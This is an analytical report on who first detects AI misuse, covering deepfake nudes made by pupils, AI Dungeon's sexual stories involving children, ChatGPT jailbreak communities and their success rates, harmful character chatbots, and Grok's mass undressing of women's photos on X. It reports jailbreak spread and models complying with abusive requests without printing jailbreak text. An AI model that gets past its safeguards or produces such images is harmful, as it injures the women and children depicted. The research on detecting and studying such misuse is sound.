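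Associated Press' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* notes that nobody formally verified the lists. Perryer (2024), in *Deepfake deluge enrages South Korea*, tried to check the claims and found that many screenshots didn't show the name of the group they came from. It was also unclear whether the people who posted them were victims or were repeating what others had told them. By early September the education ministry had received reports from 196 schools and referred 179 of them to the police. These reports confirm that the problem was widespread, but not that the list of 500 was accurate, because the schools that reported to the ministry may not be the ones on the map.

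The lists did bring in evidence. The police received 88 reports from 26 to 29 August, compared with about ten a week from January to July. They had already identified 24 suspects, many of them because victims had named them (Lee, 2024, *South Korean police launch preliminary probe into Telegram*). Woo Jong-soo, the head of investigations, thought victims were now reporting incidents they would once have let pass, and compared this to the Me Too movement (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2024, *S. Korea*). The jump in reports is therefore weak evidence that the abuse itself was growing that week.

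Most of the rooms that Asia Economy was tracking closed after the media coverage, which made it hard to estimate how many people had been in them. Perpetrators gathered in an online community to trade advice on dealing with the police. One wrote that he was still in high school, had run two deepfake chat rooms, and wondered how much trouble he was in.

### What the Korean police figures cover

Teenagers make up most of the suspects in every set of police figures, but the figures differ in what they count.

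| Period | Who was counted | Teenagers' share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Suspects in fake sexual video crimes | 65.4% | The Korea Times |
| 2022 | Same | 61.2% | The Korea Times |
| 2023 | Same | 75.8% | The Korea Times |
| January to July 2024 | 178 suspects booked for sexual deepfake crimes | 74% (ages 10 to 19) | Gong |
| January to about September 2024 | 387 people detained over alleged deepfake crimes | More than 80% | Associated Press |
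| November 2024 to October 2025 | Suspects in cybersexual violence, or only those in deepfake cases | Nearly 62% | Moon |

The 74% figure comes from Gong (2024), in *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes*, and covers only the suspects whom the police had booked when people had reported 297 cases. The latest figure, 62%, comes from Moon (2025), in *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*. The police apprehended 3,557 people for all forms of cybersexual violence and recorded 1,553 deepfake cases, the largest category, but Moon does not make clear which of these two groups the 62% describes.

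The teenage shares of 74% and 62% aren't comparable, so they don't show a fall. If the later figure covers all cybersexual violence, it includes crimes unrelated to deepfakes. If it covers only deepfake cases, the category had still changed. Korean authorities also count cases in which offenders use AI to deceive or blackmail children, and the new law had added people who only watched or possessed the material.

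These figures may also overstate how much of the abuse teenagers commit, because police made arrests in only about half of deepfake cases from 2021 to 2023, and a boy whose victim sits next to him in class is easier to identify than an anonymous adult on Telegram. The victims who named suspects in August 2024 presumably named people they knew. The 2024 figures fit this explanation if "booked" and "detained" mean the same thing, because teenagers would then make up at least 85% of the suspects added after July, a larger share than before the alarm.

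Figures on victims have a similar limitation, because they count only people who report. Of the 527 victims who reported deepfake crimes to the police from 2021 to 2023, 59.8% were teenagers. The number of teenage victims rose from 53 in 2021 to 181 in 2023. From January to early November 2024, more than 900 pupils, teachers and other school staff told the education authorities they were victims.

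### How common is it elsewhere?

The news site Indicator and the magazine WIRED have mapped 88 cases in 28 countries in which someone used AI tools to "undress" girls and young women at schools. These cases affected more than 640 children. The real number of victims is much larger, partly because many of the news articles used for the map don't state how many pupils were involved. A single case can have dozens of victims. At Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, two boys made about 350 images of at least 59 girls in 2023 and 2024. They received probation in March 2026, Fortune (2026) reports.

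Surveys reach victims who never appear in the news, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Indicator cites a UNICEF estimate that sexual deepfakes have victimised as many as 1.2 million children in 11 countries. It does not describe the sample or give the survey question. The estimate may also include images that classmates did not make, so it should not be read as a count of school cases.

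Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in September and October 2024. *More Teens Than You Think Have Been 'Deepfake' Targets* (Banerji, 2025) reports that one in eight said they "personally know someone" who had been the target of deepfake nudes, and one in 17 said they had been targets themselves. Among those aged 13 to 17, one in ten knew a target. Several respondents may know the same victim, so the one-in-17 figure is a better measure of how many people have been targeted.

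Only 2% of Thorn's respondents, about 24 people, said they had made such images. Of these, 71% had found the technology on social media and 53% through a search engine. The percentages are very uncertain with so few people, but they are consistent with the Spanish and Korean cases, which involved links on Telegram and X. Pupils seem to come across these tools on the platforms they use every day.

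The Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online, surveyed American pupils in grades 9 to 12 and teachers and parents of grades 6 to 12 in the summer of 2024. It found that 40% of pupils, 29% of teachers and 17% of parents knew of a deepfake of someone associated with their or their child's school that had been shared in the 2023–24 school year. 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows* describes these as explicit deepfakes, but Langreo (2024), in *Students Are Sharing Sexually Explicit ‘Deepfakes.’ Are Schools Prepared?*, reports the question without that restriction. The 40% may therefore include other fakes, such as a faked recording of a principal making racist remarks. A whole school can also know of a single case, so the 40% does not show how many deepfakes were shared.

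In a poll of secondary teachers in England, 23% were aware of a pupil at their school who had created a sexual AI image of a classmate, according to Schools Week.

### How schools receive reports

School staff who receive a report of fake nudes may not know what to do with it. In autumn 2023, parents in Issaquah, near Seattle, complained to the police about explicit AI images of their 14- and 15-year-old daughters. A detective asked an assistant principal why the school had not reported the matter. She asked "what was she supposed to report", according to the police record quoted by Singer. The detective told her that the law requires schools to report sexual abuse, including possible child sexual abuse material. The district's lawyers thought it did not have to report fake images to the police.

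404 Media obtained police reports on what appears to be the same case. Three separate parents had told the police about it, and the school had assigned its internal investigation to a staff member who was herself a victim of AI-made nudes.

Beverly Vista Middle School in Beverly Hills acted much faster than Issaquah, though it had no better technology. Its leaders immediately treated fake nudes as a serious matter. When administrators learned in February 2024 that boys had made explicit images of girls aged 12 and 13, they contacted the police and wrote to every parent in the district. Two weeks later the school board approved the expulsion of five pupils.

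Clear rules would make that decision depend less on who is in charge. New guidance in England requires schools to treat sexual AI images of children as a safeguarding incident, as they would real photographs. In the American survey, 60% of teachers had not heard of their school or district sharing any policy on intimate images, real or fake, with staff. Yet 71% of the teachers surveyed said that pupils caught sharing sexual deepfakes had been expelled, referred to the police or suspended for more than three days. Such penalties might discourage a boy from reporting his friends, although the pupils in the survey supported harsh punishment more often than adults did.

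Training has been slow to improve. In September 2024 the research centre of Education Week, an American newspaper on schools, surveyed more than 1,100 teachers, principals and district leaders. Over half had received no training on deepfakes or thought it was poor, and 7% called it good. Banerji (2026) wrote on 4 November, in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*, that the centre's latest survey indicates many educators still "aren't well-versed on the risk of deepfakes". In August, Banerji (2026) reported in *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?* that pupils are making more deepfakes.

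Pupils notice when adults know little about deepfakes. Education Week (2025) reports that Sameer Hinduja, who studies cyberbullying, advises schools to update their rules on deepfakes and explain them better, so that pupils don't think the staff are "completely oblivious".

### Do pupils invent this abuse?

Pupils seem to have adopted the technique for making fake nudes rather than invented it. In Almendralejo, Westfield and the Korean chat rooms, they used finished tools that other people had built and advertised. Adult hobbyists and commercial developers had come up with the technique years earlier.

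Pupils were probably not the first to make fake nudes of people they knew. Reddit users were doing so by early 2018, though some of those anonymous users may have been pupils. In Korea, the men in the Seoul National University case were targeting fellow students by 2021, but teenagers already made up almost two thirds of deepfake suspects that year. The August 2024 alarm showed how far an existing practice had spread through schools.

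A schoolboy can find photos of dozens of girls at his school on Instagram, and everyone he shows the fakes to will recognise the girls, whereas forum users have usually never met the women in the photos that other members supply. Because the viewers know her, fake nudes of a classmate can do great harm without leaving a small group chat, where a developer or an outside researcher is unlikely to see them.

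### Why girls and parents notice before institutions

Girls hear rumours about the images because they share classrooms and friends with the boys in the group chats where the images circulate. The girls usually aren't in those chats themselves, and neither are adults at the school. In Korea, many victims found out because someone sent them the images. The people who tormented Ruma, and those who contacted a student called Heejin in August 2024, frightened their victims as part of the abuse.

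A girl also knows at once that the picture is false, because she never posed for it, but other people may not. One of the girls in Almendralejo swore to her parents that she had done nothing. A teacher who hears a rumour about a nude photo has to work out whether the photo exists, whether it is real and whether a fake counts as abuse. The first two questions were almost impossible to answer at Westfield, and the third delayed the school's report at Issaquah.

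Parents as a group are poorly informed, as the 17% in the American survey shows. The parents who raise the alarm are those whose daughters confide in them. They can go to the police or the press before the school finishes its inquiry. But in Thorn's survey, 16% of those targeted did not seek support, out of shame, self-blame or fear that nobody would believe them.

The Korean authorities knew about the problem before the lists and the map appeared, so late detection was not their main failure. Victims had gone to the police in 2021 and 2023, and the police kept annual statistics on teenage victims. One student said that officers had told a victim at her university not to pursue her case, because it was "not really a crime" if the photos were fake. Millions of people saw the lists and the map, though these were less reliable evidence than the earlier complaints.

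Press coverage also over-represents families who speak out, because reporters don't hear about incidents that schools handle quietly. Some images are never discovered because the people who made them don't share them. In Thorn's survey, 27% of those who had made deepfake nudes said they had kept them to themselves.

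## What do jailbreakers and role-play hobbyists find first?

People who write fiction with a chatbot, or who try to defeat its safeguards, often find its weak points soon after release. An early example is AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that the Utah start-up Latitude launched in December 2019. Players type what their character does, and a language model writes what happens next. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that the game attracted 100,000 players in its first month. The game first used a model that OpenAI had released openly, and in July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a more powerful model that OpenAI hosted. OpenAI required most customers to filter out sexual content, hate speech and profanity, but it exempted Latitude.

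### Who saw what in AI Dungeon?

Players were the first to notice a problem. Within days of the launch, Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton wrote on Reddit that several players had sent him examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable". In the game's early months, players also posted warnings that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. They seem to have been describing an error, since the model could introduce sexual themes unprompted.

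Other players deliberately asked for sexual scenes involving children. Latitude's staff banned the players they learned about, at least some of them before OpenAI raised the matter, so Latitude knew of the deliberate misuse first. OpenAI found out in April 2021, when a new monitoring system showed that some players were typing words that made the game produce such stories. By then the game had been open for about 16 months and had used GPT-3 for nine months.

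On 26 April Latitude began to test a filter without telling players, Utah Business reports. Players noticed that week because the game was flagging more of their stories, according to VICE. The filter was crude, and players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" could set it off. They were also angry that staff planned to read flagged stories, which many had considered private. One player used a security flaw to download several hundred thousand stories and found sexually explicit words in 31% of a sample of 188,000. His figure doesn't show how many of those explicit stories involved children.

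Latitude's own account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, puts more emphasis on a rule change. It says that OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit such material, a change Latitude supported, but gave Latitude very little time to build a filter or adopt OpenAI's stricter one. Both accounts can be true. If the rule was new, OpenAI was slow partly because it failed to anticipate the misuse, not only because it failed to detect it.

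Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* reports that Latitude later stopped blocking players whose requests triggered OpenAI's filter and had its own models answer those requests instead. This reduced false alarms, but OpenAI's model no longer handled the requests that its filter flagged as most suspect. Under its current policy, AI Dungeon limits what the model can write about the sexual exploitation of children, but it doesn't moderate unpublished single-player stories, and no human reviews cases where the model reaches those limits. This restores players' privacy, but Latitude probably has to rely on them to report any new misuse.

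The AI Incident Database's *Incident 402* dates the case to April 2021 and is based on a single report, the WIRED article. A researcher who used only that entry would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's monitoring had discovered the problem, although players had posted about a closely related problem roughly a year earlier.

### The first year of ChatGPT jailbreaks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users were sharing jailbreaks for it before the end of December. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts, dated December 2022 to December 2023, from 14 online sources. It classed 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mainly because users had labelled them that way.

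Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 (79%) shared only one. Another 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific, a Discord user, refined and posted 36 jailbreaks on three servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. One person can have several accounts, so these figures only approximate the number of people.

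Shen and colleagues also grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording into 131 families, which they call "communities". About 91% of the families contained fewer than nine jailbreaks, and these typically involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families involved 24 accounts on average and lasted 208 days. The researchers suggest that users copy and adapt the jailbreaks that work, and that the others soon disappear.

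The oldest large family of jailbreaks first appeared on 8 January 2023 in a Reddit forum for sharing prompts, and variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. Jailbreaks generally started on Reddit or Discord and reached websites that collect prompts an average of 23 days later. This pattern weakened during the year, and from September 2023 more than three quarters of new jailbreaks came from the websites. Two of the large families appeared only on one such site.

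One family of jailbreaks took far longer to spread. It began on Discord, where users asked one another not to post the jailbreaks publicly, to avoid detection. It took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues could observe it because they had joined the server through an invitation link that anyone could find. The data would miss groups that vet their members, and those groups' jailbreaks would seem to begin wherever somebody first leaked them.

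### Do jailbreaks start on Discord?

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) used automated agents to search online communities for jailbreaks from January to May 2025. After removing duplicates, they had 198 jailbreaks, and they describe 85 of them (42.9%) as first seen on Discord. The table compares their sources with those of Shen and colleagues.

| Where the researchers found the jailbreaks | Shen and colleagues, December 2022 to December 2023 | Gasmi and colleagues, January to May 2025 |
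|---|---|---|
| Discord | 469 (33.4%) | 85 (42.9%) |
| Reddit | 425 (30.2%) | 62 (31.3%) |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 509 (36.2%) | Not covered |
| GitHub, a site for sharing code | Not covered | 36 (18.2%) |
| Security forums | Not covered | 15 (7.6%) |
| X | Not covered | None |
| Ready-made datasets | 2 (0.1%) | Not covered |

Discord's share is almost ten percentage points higher in the later study, but the two shares aren't directly comparable because Gasmi and colleagues left out prompt-sharing websites, the largest source in the earlier study. Among jailbreaks from Discord and Reddit, which both teams covered, Discord's share is 52% in the first study and 58% in the second. That difference could easily be chance, since the later study has only 147 jailbreaks from these two platforms.

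The results also depend on which venues the researchers chose within each platform. More than half of the Reddit jailbreaks collected by Shen and colleagues came from r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum devoted to the subject. Gasmi and colleagues list three Reddit forums, all on broader topics. Adding r/ChatGPTJailbreak might have put Reddit ahead of Discord. For Discord, Shen and colleagues searched a public directory for servers associated with "ChatGPT", looked at the 20 with the most members and kept six. Both datasets therefore favour large, public venues, and Gasmi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs covers only English-language ones.

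Gasmi and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks take shape on Discord before they move to slower platforms. Their data can't establish that order, because they took a single snapshot and left tracking the spread of jailbreaks to future work. The earlier study did follow jailbreaks over time, and it supports the weaker claim that in most of 2023 they appeared on Reddit and Discord before the websites.

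### Communities that build harmful characters

Many role-play hobbyists now use *character chatbots*, which give a language model a name, a personality and a backstory. *Character Flaws*, a 2025 study by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, examined characters active on five popular platforms on 31 January 2025. It also analysed popular posts from eight Reddit forums, archived 4chan discussions, public Discord servers, and X accounts that discuss eating disorders and self-harm.

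The researchers found over 10,000 characters that creators had labelled as sexualised minors or that took part in sexual role-play about minors. Almost all were on one site where users share character files, with 7,140 characters in one category and around 4,000 in the other. The other four platforms together had just over 100. The total therefore mostly reflects one poorly policed site and is a much weaker guide to character chatbots in general.

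The count is also a poor measure of how many people use such characters. One character on a different platform had 4.5 million chats, many times more than the popular examples Graphika cites from the main site. The true number of characters may be higher, because some creators disguise their characters' ages to evade moderators.

No real child appears in most of these stories or in those from AI Dungeon, so it is debatable whether they count as misuse in the sense of harming someone. Some characters depict real people, though, including a teenage version of a living actress. The case for calling purely fictional stories misuse depends on whether they lead to harm later. Graphika regards them as a possible gateway to illegal material, and CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* refers to research in which virtual abuse material deepened people's addiction and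 led to escalation. OpenAI and Latitude prohibited the stories in 2021, while that question was still open.

The creators came from two kinds of group. Some belonged to networks that existed before chatbots, such as people who encourage one another's eating disorders and fans of serial killers. Graphika describes the eating disorder and self-harm groups as early adopters, whose members made "coaches" that urged them to eat less and "buddies" that joined in self-harm. The person at risk from these characters is often the user, who may also have built them. The other creators met through an interest in getting models to write sexual material, mostly on 4chan, Discord and specialised Reddit forums.

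Extremist characters were much rarer. None of the five platforms had more than 50, out of tens or hundreds of thousands of user-made characters, and Graphika attributes most of the non-sexual ones to individuals acting alone. A harmful use may spread less without a community to share advice and set challenges, but the low numbers could also reflect stricter moderation or weaker demand.

Members of the sexual role-play groups routinely test new models. On 4chan they maintain a public page that rates each new model for role-play, including erotic role-play. The page might give an early sign that a release has weak safeguards, but Graphika doesn't report how soon after a release the ratings appear. Many of the characters also work with hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Users connect to these with access keys, some of which members resell. Criminals also sell access to bypassed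 models, Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. When a model is hosted, its developer can notice the requests before any outside researcher does.

### The ban on r/ChatGPTJailbreak

In 2023 r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, and Shen and colleagues collected jailbreaks that 183 accounts had posted there. Only about one member in 70 had contributed, so most had apparently come to read or use what others posted. By December 2025 the forum had more than 229,000 members (PiunikaWeb, 2025).

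By then some of them were targeting real women. The Kenyan newspaper The Star (2025) describes the forum as a hub for ways to get Google's Gemini to alter the clothing in photographs. In one thread, a user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked for a version in a bikini, which another user supplied. WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* made the case public on 23 December. Reddit removed the request and the image after the magazine contacted it. WIRED is the first known to have noticed the case, although forum members may have seen the thread earlier and said nothing.

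Reddit had banned the whole forum by 18 December. It cited its rule against breaking the site, not its rule against intimate images shared without consent. WIRED must have contacted Reddit before publishing, so its questions may have prompted the ban, but Reddit didn't say so. The *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* from Senator Schiff's office (January 2026) cited the case as an example of how easily people can make and share such images.

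The ban also closed a place where developers and researchers could read new jailbreaks without an invitation. PiunikaWeb reported on the day of the ban that members were moving to Discord and decentralised platforms. It was too early to tell how many would go, but if many did, new jailbreaks may take longer to reach outsiders' attention, as the secretive Discord family did in 2023. X's new terms, due to take effect on 15 January 2026, also forbade jailbreaking and allowed the company to close the accounts of people who did it.

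### Why people do it

None of the three research teams interviewed members of these groups, so evidence about the members' motives comes from their posts and a few conversations with journalists.

Many jailbreakers began for fun. PiunikaWeb compares the jailbreaking of 2022, which mostly meant getting ChatGPT to tell a forbidden joke, to the early hobby of unlocking iPhones. The large share of accounts that posted only one jailbreak is consistent with casual curiosity.

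Sexual content is a strong motive in the role-play groups. A veteran AI Dungeon player told WIRED that GPT-3 had brought a "sheer jump in creativity and storytelling ability", which extended to sexual themes. Many players insisted that they wrote only about adults. Members of the groups that Graphika studied disagree about limits. Some on Reddit object to sexualised child characters, while contributors to 4chan's technology board show little concern. Some creators tag disturbing characters with a warning so that others can avoid them.

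People who want nothing harmful may also look for a jailbreak because they resent refusals. AI Dungeon's filter interrupted innocent stories, and a player called Mimi, who estimated she had written over a million words with the game, said the community felt "betrayed" by the plan to read private fiction. Overly strict safeguards may therefore lead more people to look for jailbreaks, including those that also unlock something dangerous.

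Members can earn status as well. On 4chan, role-play communities have held weekly contests for new characters since 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Jailbreaks often carry their makers' aliases, and users post transcripts of conversations partly to show off. On one website that Shen and colleagues studied, visitors voted on which jailbreaks worked best. Contests and votes reward people for publishing their discoveries, but not for reporting flaws privately to a developer.

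Some participants want to understand how models fail. Research is the most respectable motive, but also the hardest to measure, because an anonymous post gives little indication of whether its author shares it. Graphika found that members of the character communities read and exchange academic work on jailbreaks, so the hobbyists aren't always ahead of the researchers. Gasmi and colleagues write that communities often share bypasses weeks or months before these appear in formal assessments, but their study doesn't compare the dates of the posts and the assessments.

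### Do they serve as unpaid testers?

Defenders of jailbreaking argue that it reveals weaknesses that developers need to know about. This reduces harm only if the developer learns of a jailbreak and fixes the weakness before many people abuse it. Shen and colleagues tested jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and their results give some evidence of how long OpenAI took to do this. The test questions covered 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted.

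| Version of GPT-3.5 (2023) | Answered without a jailbreak | Answered with jailbreaks from the 11 large families | Answered with a sample from smaller families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The first column is high because the restricted subjects included legal and financial advice, which the model often gave anyway. Jailbreaks made a much larger difference for questions about illegal activity, raising the share that the March version answered from 5% to 52%. Dolly, an open-weight model, answered 86% of all the questions without a jailbreak, so its users had little need for these communities.

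The sharp drop in November suggests that OpenAI had learned from public jailbreaks. Many of them stopped working altogether, and the model refused to do even a simple sum when the question included one. The researchers infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. To that extent, the hobbyists acted as testers, intentionally or not.

The improvement was slow and incomplete. The oldest large family appeared publicly 302 days before the November version, and jailbreaks usually took only about three weeks to reach the websites where less skilled users could find them. OpenAI may have blocked some of them in ChatGPT itself in the meantime, but tests of three fixed versions wouldn't show that. The researchers could also partly undo the new safeguard. Three jailbreaks from the smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time, and two of those came from Discord. A developer watching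 only the most popular jailbreaks would probably have missed them.

Publicly shared jailbreaks seem to have been much weaker by 2025. Gasmi and colleagues tried theirs, in many altered forms, on nine newer commercial models, and 2.0% of the attempts succeeded. Their questions and methods differ too much from those of the earlier tests for a direct comparison, and a low success rate per attempt is only limited reassurance when a user can keep trying at no cost.

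Posting a jailbreak on a forum is a poor way to report it. The developer learns of it only if an employee reads the forum, while any reader who wants to misuse the model can copy it immediately. Even a direct report may go unanswered. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, but only LMSYS had acknowledged the findings by the time they submitted their paper. Bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws privately, and detectors that learn from new jailbreaks could preserve more of the benefit of finding jailbreaks while reducing the harm.

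The testing argument is weakest when there is a victim. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a forbidden paragraph and posts the result may expose a flaw before it hurts anybody. Users who altered a stranger's picture to show her in a bikini had already harmed her by the time they exposed the flaw, and developers had known for years that people wanted to make such pictures.

Developers also invite outside experts to run such tests. Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had government bodies, private organisations and its own staff attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and the company disabled the model for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak.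 In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method exposed only a few minor software flaws that were already known. The statement doesn't identify who discovered the method, so the case doesn't show that hobbyists found something the invited testers had missed. The invited testers had found no jailbreak that broadly defeated the safeguards, but that didn't rule out narrower ones, and Anthropic suspects that perfect resistance isn't yet possible.

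## How fast is a public product abused, and who warns first?

People usually start abusing a free AI product within days of its launch, and journalists or researchers often report the abuse in the same week. The table lists five well-known cases. Two of the outlets in it, 404 Media and the investigative group Bellingcat, later helped expose the abuse of Grok, the chatbot on the social platform X.

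| Product | Public launch | First reported abuse | What the firm changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft's chatbot on Twitter | 23 March 2016 | Within a day: users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages | Microsoft took it offline on 24 March and apologised on 25 March |
| ElevenLabs' voice cloning | 23 January 2023 | 30 January, Motherboard: 4chan users had cloned celebrities' voices for hateful recordings | Within days ElevenLabs limited cloning to paying customers |
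| Bing Image Creator with DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model | 3 October 2023 | By 6 October, 404 Media and Bellingcat: 4chan users were mass-producing racist propaganda | Microsoft tightened its filters in the following weeks |
| Microsoft Designer, an image tool | Open preview in April 2023 | 25 January 2024, 404 Media: sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift came from a Telegram group | Microsoft had closed the loopholes by 29 January |
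| Sora 2, OpenAI's video app | 30 September 2025, by invitation | Within days, several newspapers: violent and racist videos | On 16 October OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr.; on 20 October it promised stronger protection of people's voices and likenesses |

Designer is the exception, since it had been open to the public for about nine months. The images of Swift also circulated for longer before outsiders noticed. Graphika traced them to a 4chan thread of 6 January 2024, where users competed to get past image generators' filters. 404 Media reported on the images 19 days later, only after they had spread on X. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the explicit images, so the evidence for Designer's role comes mainly from what members of the Telegram group wrote.

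All five products were hosted, so the companies running them could respond quickly, but not every response lasted. Microsoft had tightened Bing's filters only about three months before the Swift images appeared, and Designer used the same OpenAI technology as Bing.

### Why trolling boards try new tools early

4chan users took part in the first four cases. Some wanted propaganda, and in the Bing case they swapped advice on making racist images that would appeal to people outside the board. Others treated getting past the filters as a game, as in the Swift thread. Because the posts are anonymous, it is hard to tell a committed racist from someone who only wants to shock, but both harm the people they target.

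Trolls want a reaction, so they post the results where strangers will see them, and people notice the abuse quickly. People who make sexual deepfakes for themselves or a small circle, including many in 4chan's image-making community, have more reason to keep quiet. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* quotes a Telegram user who feared that too many people were using Grok openly under women's posts and thought it "should be done in private groups".

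Some people also used Grok to make extremist material. Bouchaud's *Flash Report* for the non-profit AI Forensics found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among 20,000 images that Grok posted around the end of 2025. Indicator describes a request to add a swastika bikini to a photo of a Holocaust survivor. But there is no evidence that the abuse Grok became known for started on a trolling board. The earliest known cases come from ordinary reply threads.

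### Kenya, May 2025

Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has shared a parent company with X since March 2025. People can use Grok in a private chat inside X, in a separate app and website, or by mentioning the @Grok account in a public thread, where anyone can read its answer. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the fullest official account of the case, reports that the @Grok account began generating images in March 2025 and editing existing ones about a month later.

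A user could now reply to a woman's photo, ask @Grok to undress her, and have the result appear under her post. In the earliest dated case, a woman posted a travel picture on 3 May 2025. The next day another user asked Grok to undress her and it complied, according to the African fact-checking organisation DUBAWA.

Kenyan users of X were already objecting by 6 May, when the news site Citizen Digital published *Kenyans on X raise alarm after users use Grok AI chatbot* (Gachie, 2025). The article quotes one user who was angry that women fighting femicide now had to fight AI as well. Another asked whether victims could take legal action.

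The same day, 404 Media published its own story, *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X* (Maiberg, 2025), after a tip from Kolina Koltai, a researcher at Bellingcat. Newcombe, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, reports that dozens of users seemed to be making the requests and that the practice seemed to have first become popular in Kenya. But it may have started elsewhere. Gachie cites another Kenyan site that said people in India were doing the same.

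So the first people to notice were probably ordinary users, including women who saw altered pictures of themselves. It isn't clear whether Citizen Digital or Koltai picked up the story first.

After 404 Media's report, Grok began to answer some of the requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. When the South African activist Phumzile Van Damme asked the bot for an explanation, it replied that the incident showed "a gap in our safeguards" and that a review of policies was under way. It told another user that no direct evidence confirmed the claims. A language model generated both replies, so neither shows what anyone at xAI knew or had decided. X had not answered requests for comment from 404 Media or the fact-checkers at DUBAWA by the time each published its article.

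DUBAWA found later that month that such requests were "becoming a norm" on X. One altered image had 121,700 views by 24 May. A woman whose clothes Grok had replaced with a bra told DUBAWA that the picture was ruining her reputation. She had reported the post, but X replied that it did not break the rules. Her followers reported the account that had made the request, but X suspended it for only a few minutes.

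X's rules prohibited intimate images made or shared without consent, including some digitally altered nudes. A moderator might have decided that a bra or bikini wasn't nudity. But narrow rules don't fully explain X's record. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* describes X accounts that openly promoted nudify tools. When the group reported one such post, X again answered that it broke no rule.

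### The edit button, December 2025

In July 2025 xAI gave Grok a better image model, Grok Imagine, which was more likely to keep faces recognisable in edited pictures. On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. Within days users were making far more sexual deepfakes than in May.

The button opened Grok's separate website, but the Commissioner found that most of the concerns involved the @Grok account, which had been able to edit pictures since the spring. The button may therefore have mattered mainly because it showed millions of people that Grok could edit pictures.

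Accounts differ on how the wave of sexualized Grok images began. Copyleaks' *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025), published on 31 December, traces it to adult-content creators who asked Grok for sexual pictures of themselves to use as advertising. Other users "almost immediately" made the same requests about women who had not agreed. Copyleaks, which sells software that detects altered images, doesn't identify the first creators or date their posts. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) says the bikini trend began with famous people and mentions that Musk requested a picture of himself in a bikini.

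Both accounts can be partly right. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared his bikini picture. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many. But the abuse had started earlier. X and xAI say they learned of it on 28 December, the day the @Grok account apologised for an image of two girls, aged an estimated 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing.

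People had been using Grok against unwilling women since at least May, so the adult creators did not start the harmful use. Editing one's own picture harms nobody else. However, the creators' posts may have made the requests seem normal, and would have shown other users that Grok complied. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) calls the episode an escalation of years of abuse on the platform.

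AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief, draws on 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% of these posts were replies to somebody else's post, and 83% of the people making requests appeared to be men. This abuse is much more public than a fake nude in a school group chat, because the woman, her followers and any researcher could see both the request and the result.

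The media tab collected the account's pictures in one place, which made the abuse even easier to see. Copyleaks had used it for its review. Gamereactor's *Elon Musk's Grok AI removes media tab* reports that the tab disappeared while Grok was still fulfilling the requests. Its removal made the abuse harder to measure.

### How many images did Grok make?

Three organisations analysed large collections of Grok's images from around the turn of the year: The New York Times, AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group that studies online abuse.

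| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images analysed | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children | Images of people in minimal clothing |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
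| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million | None given |

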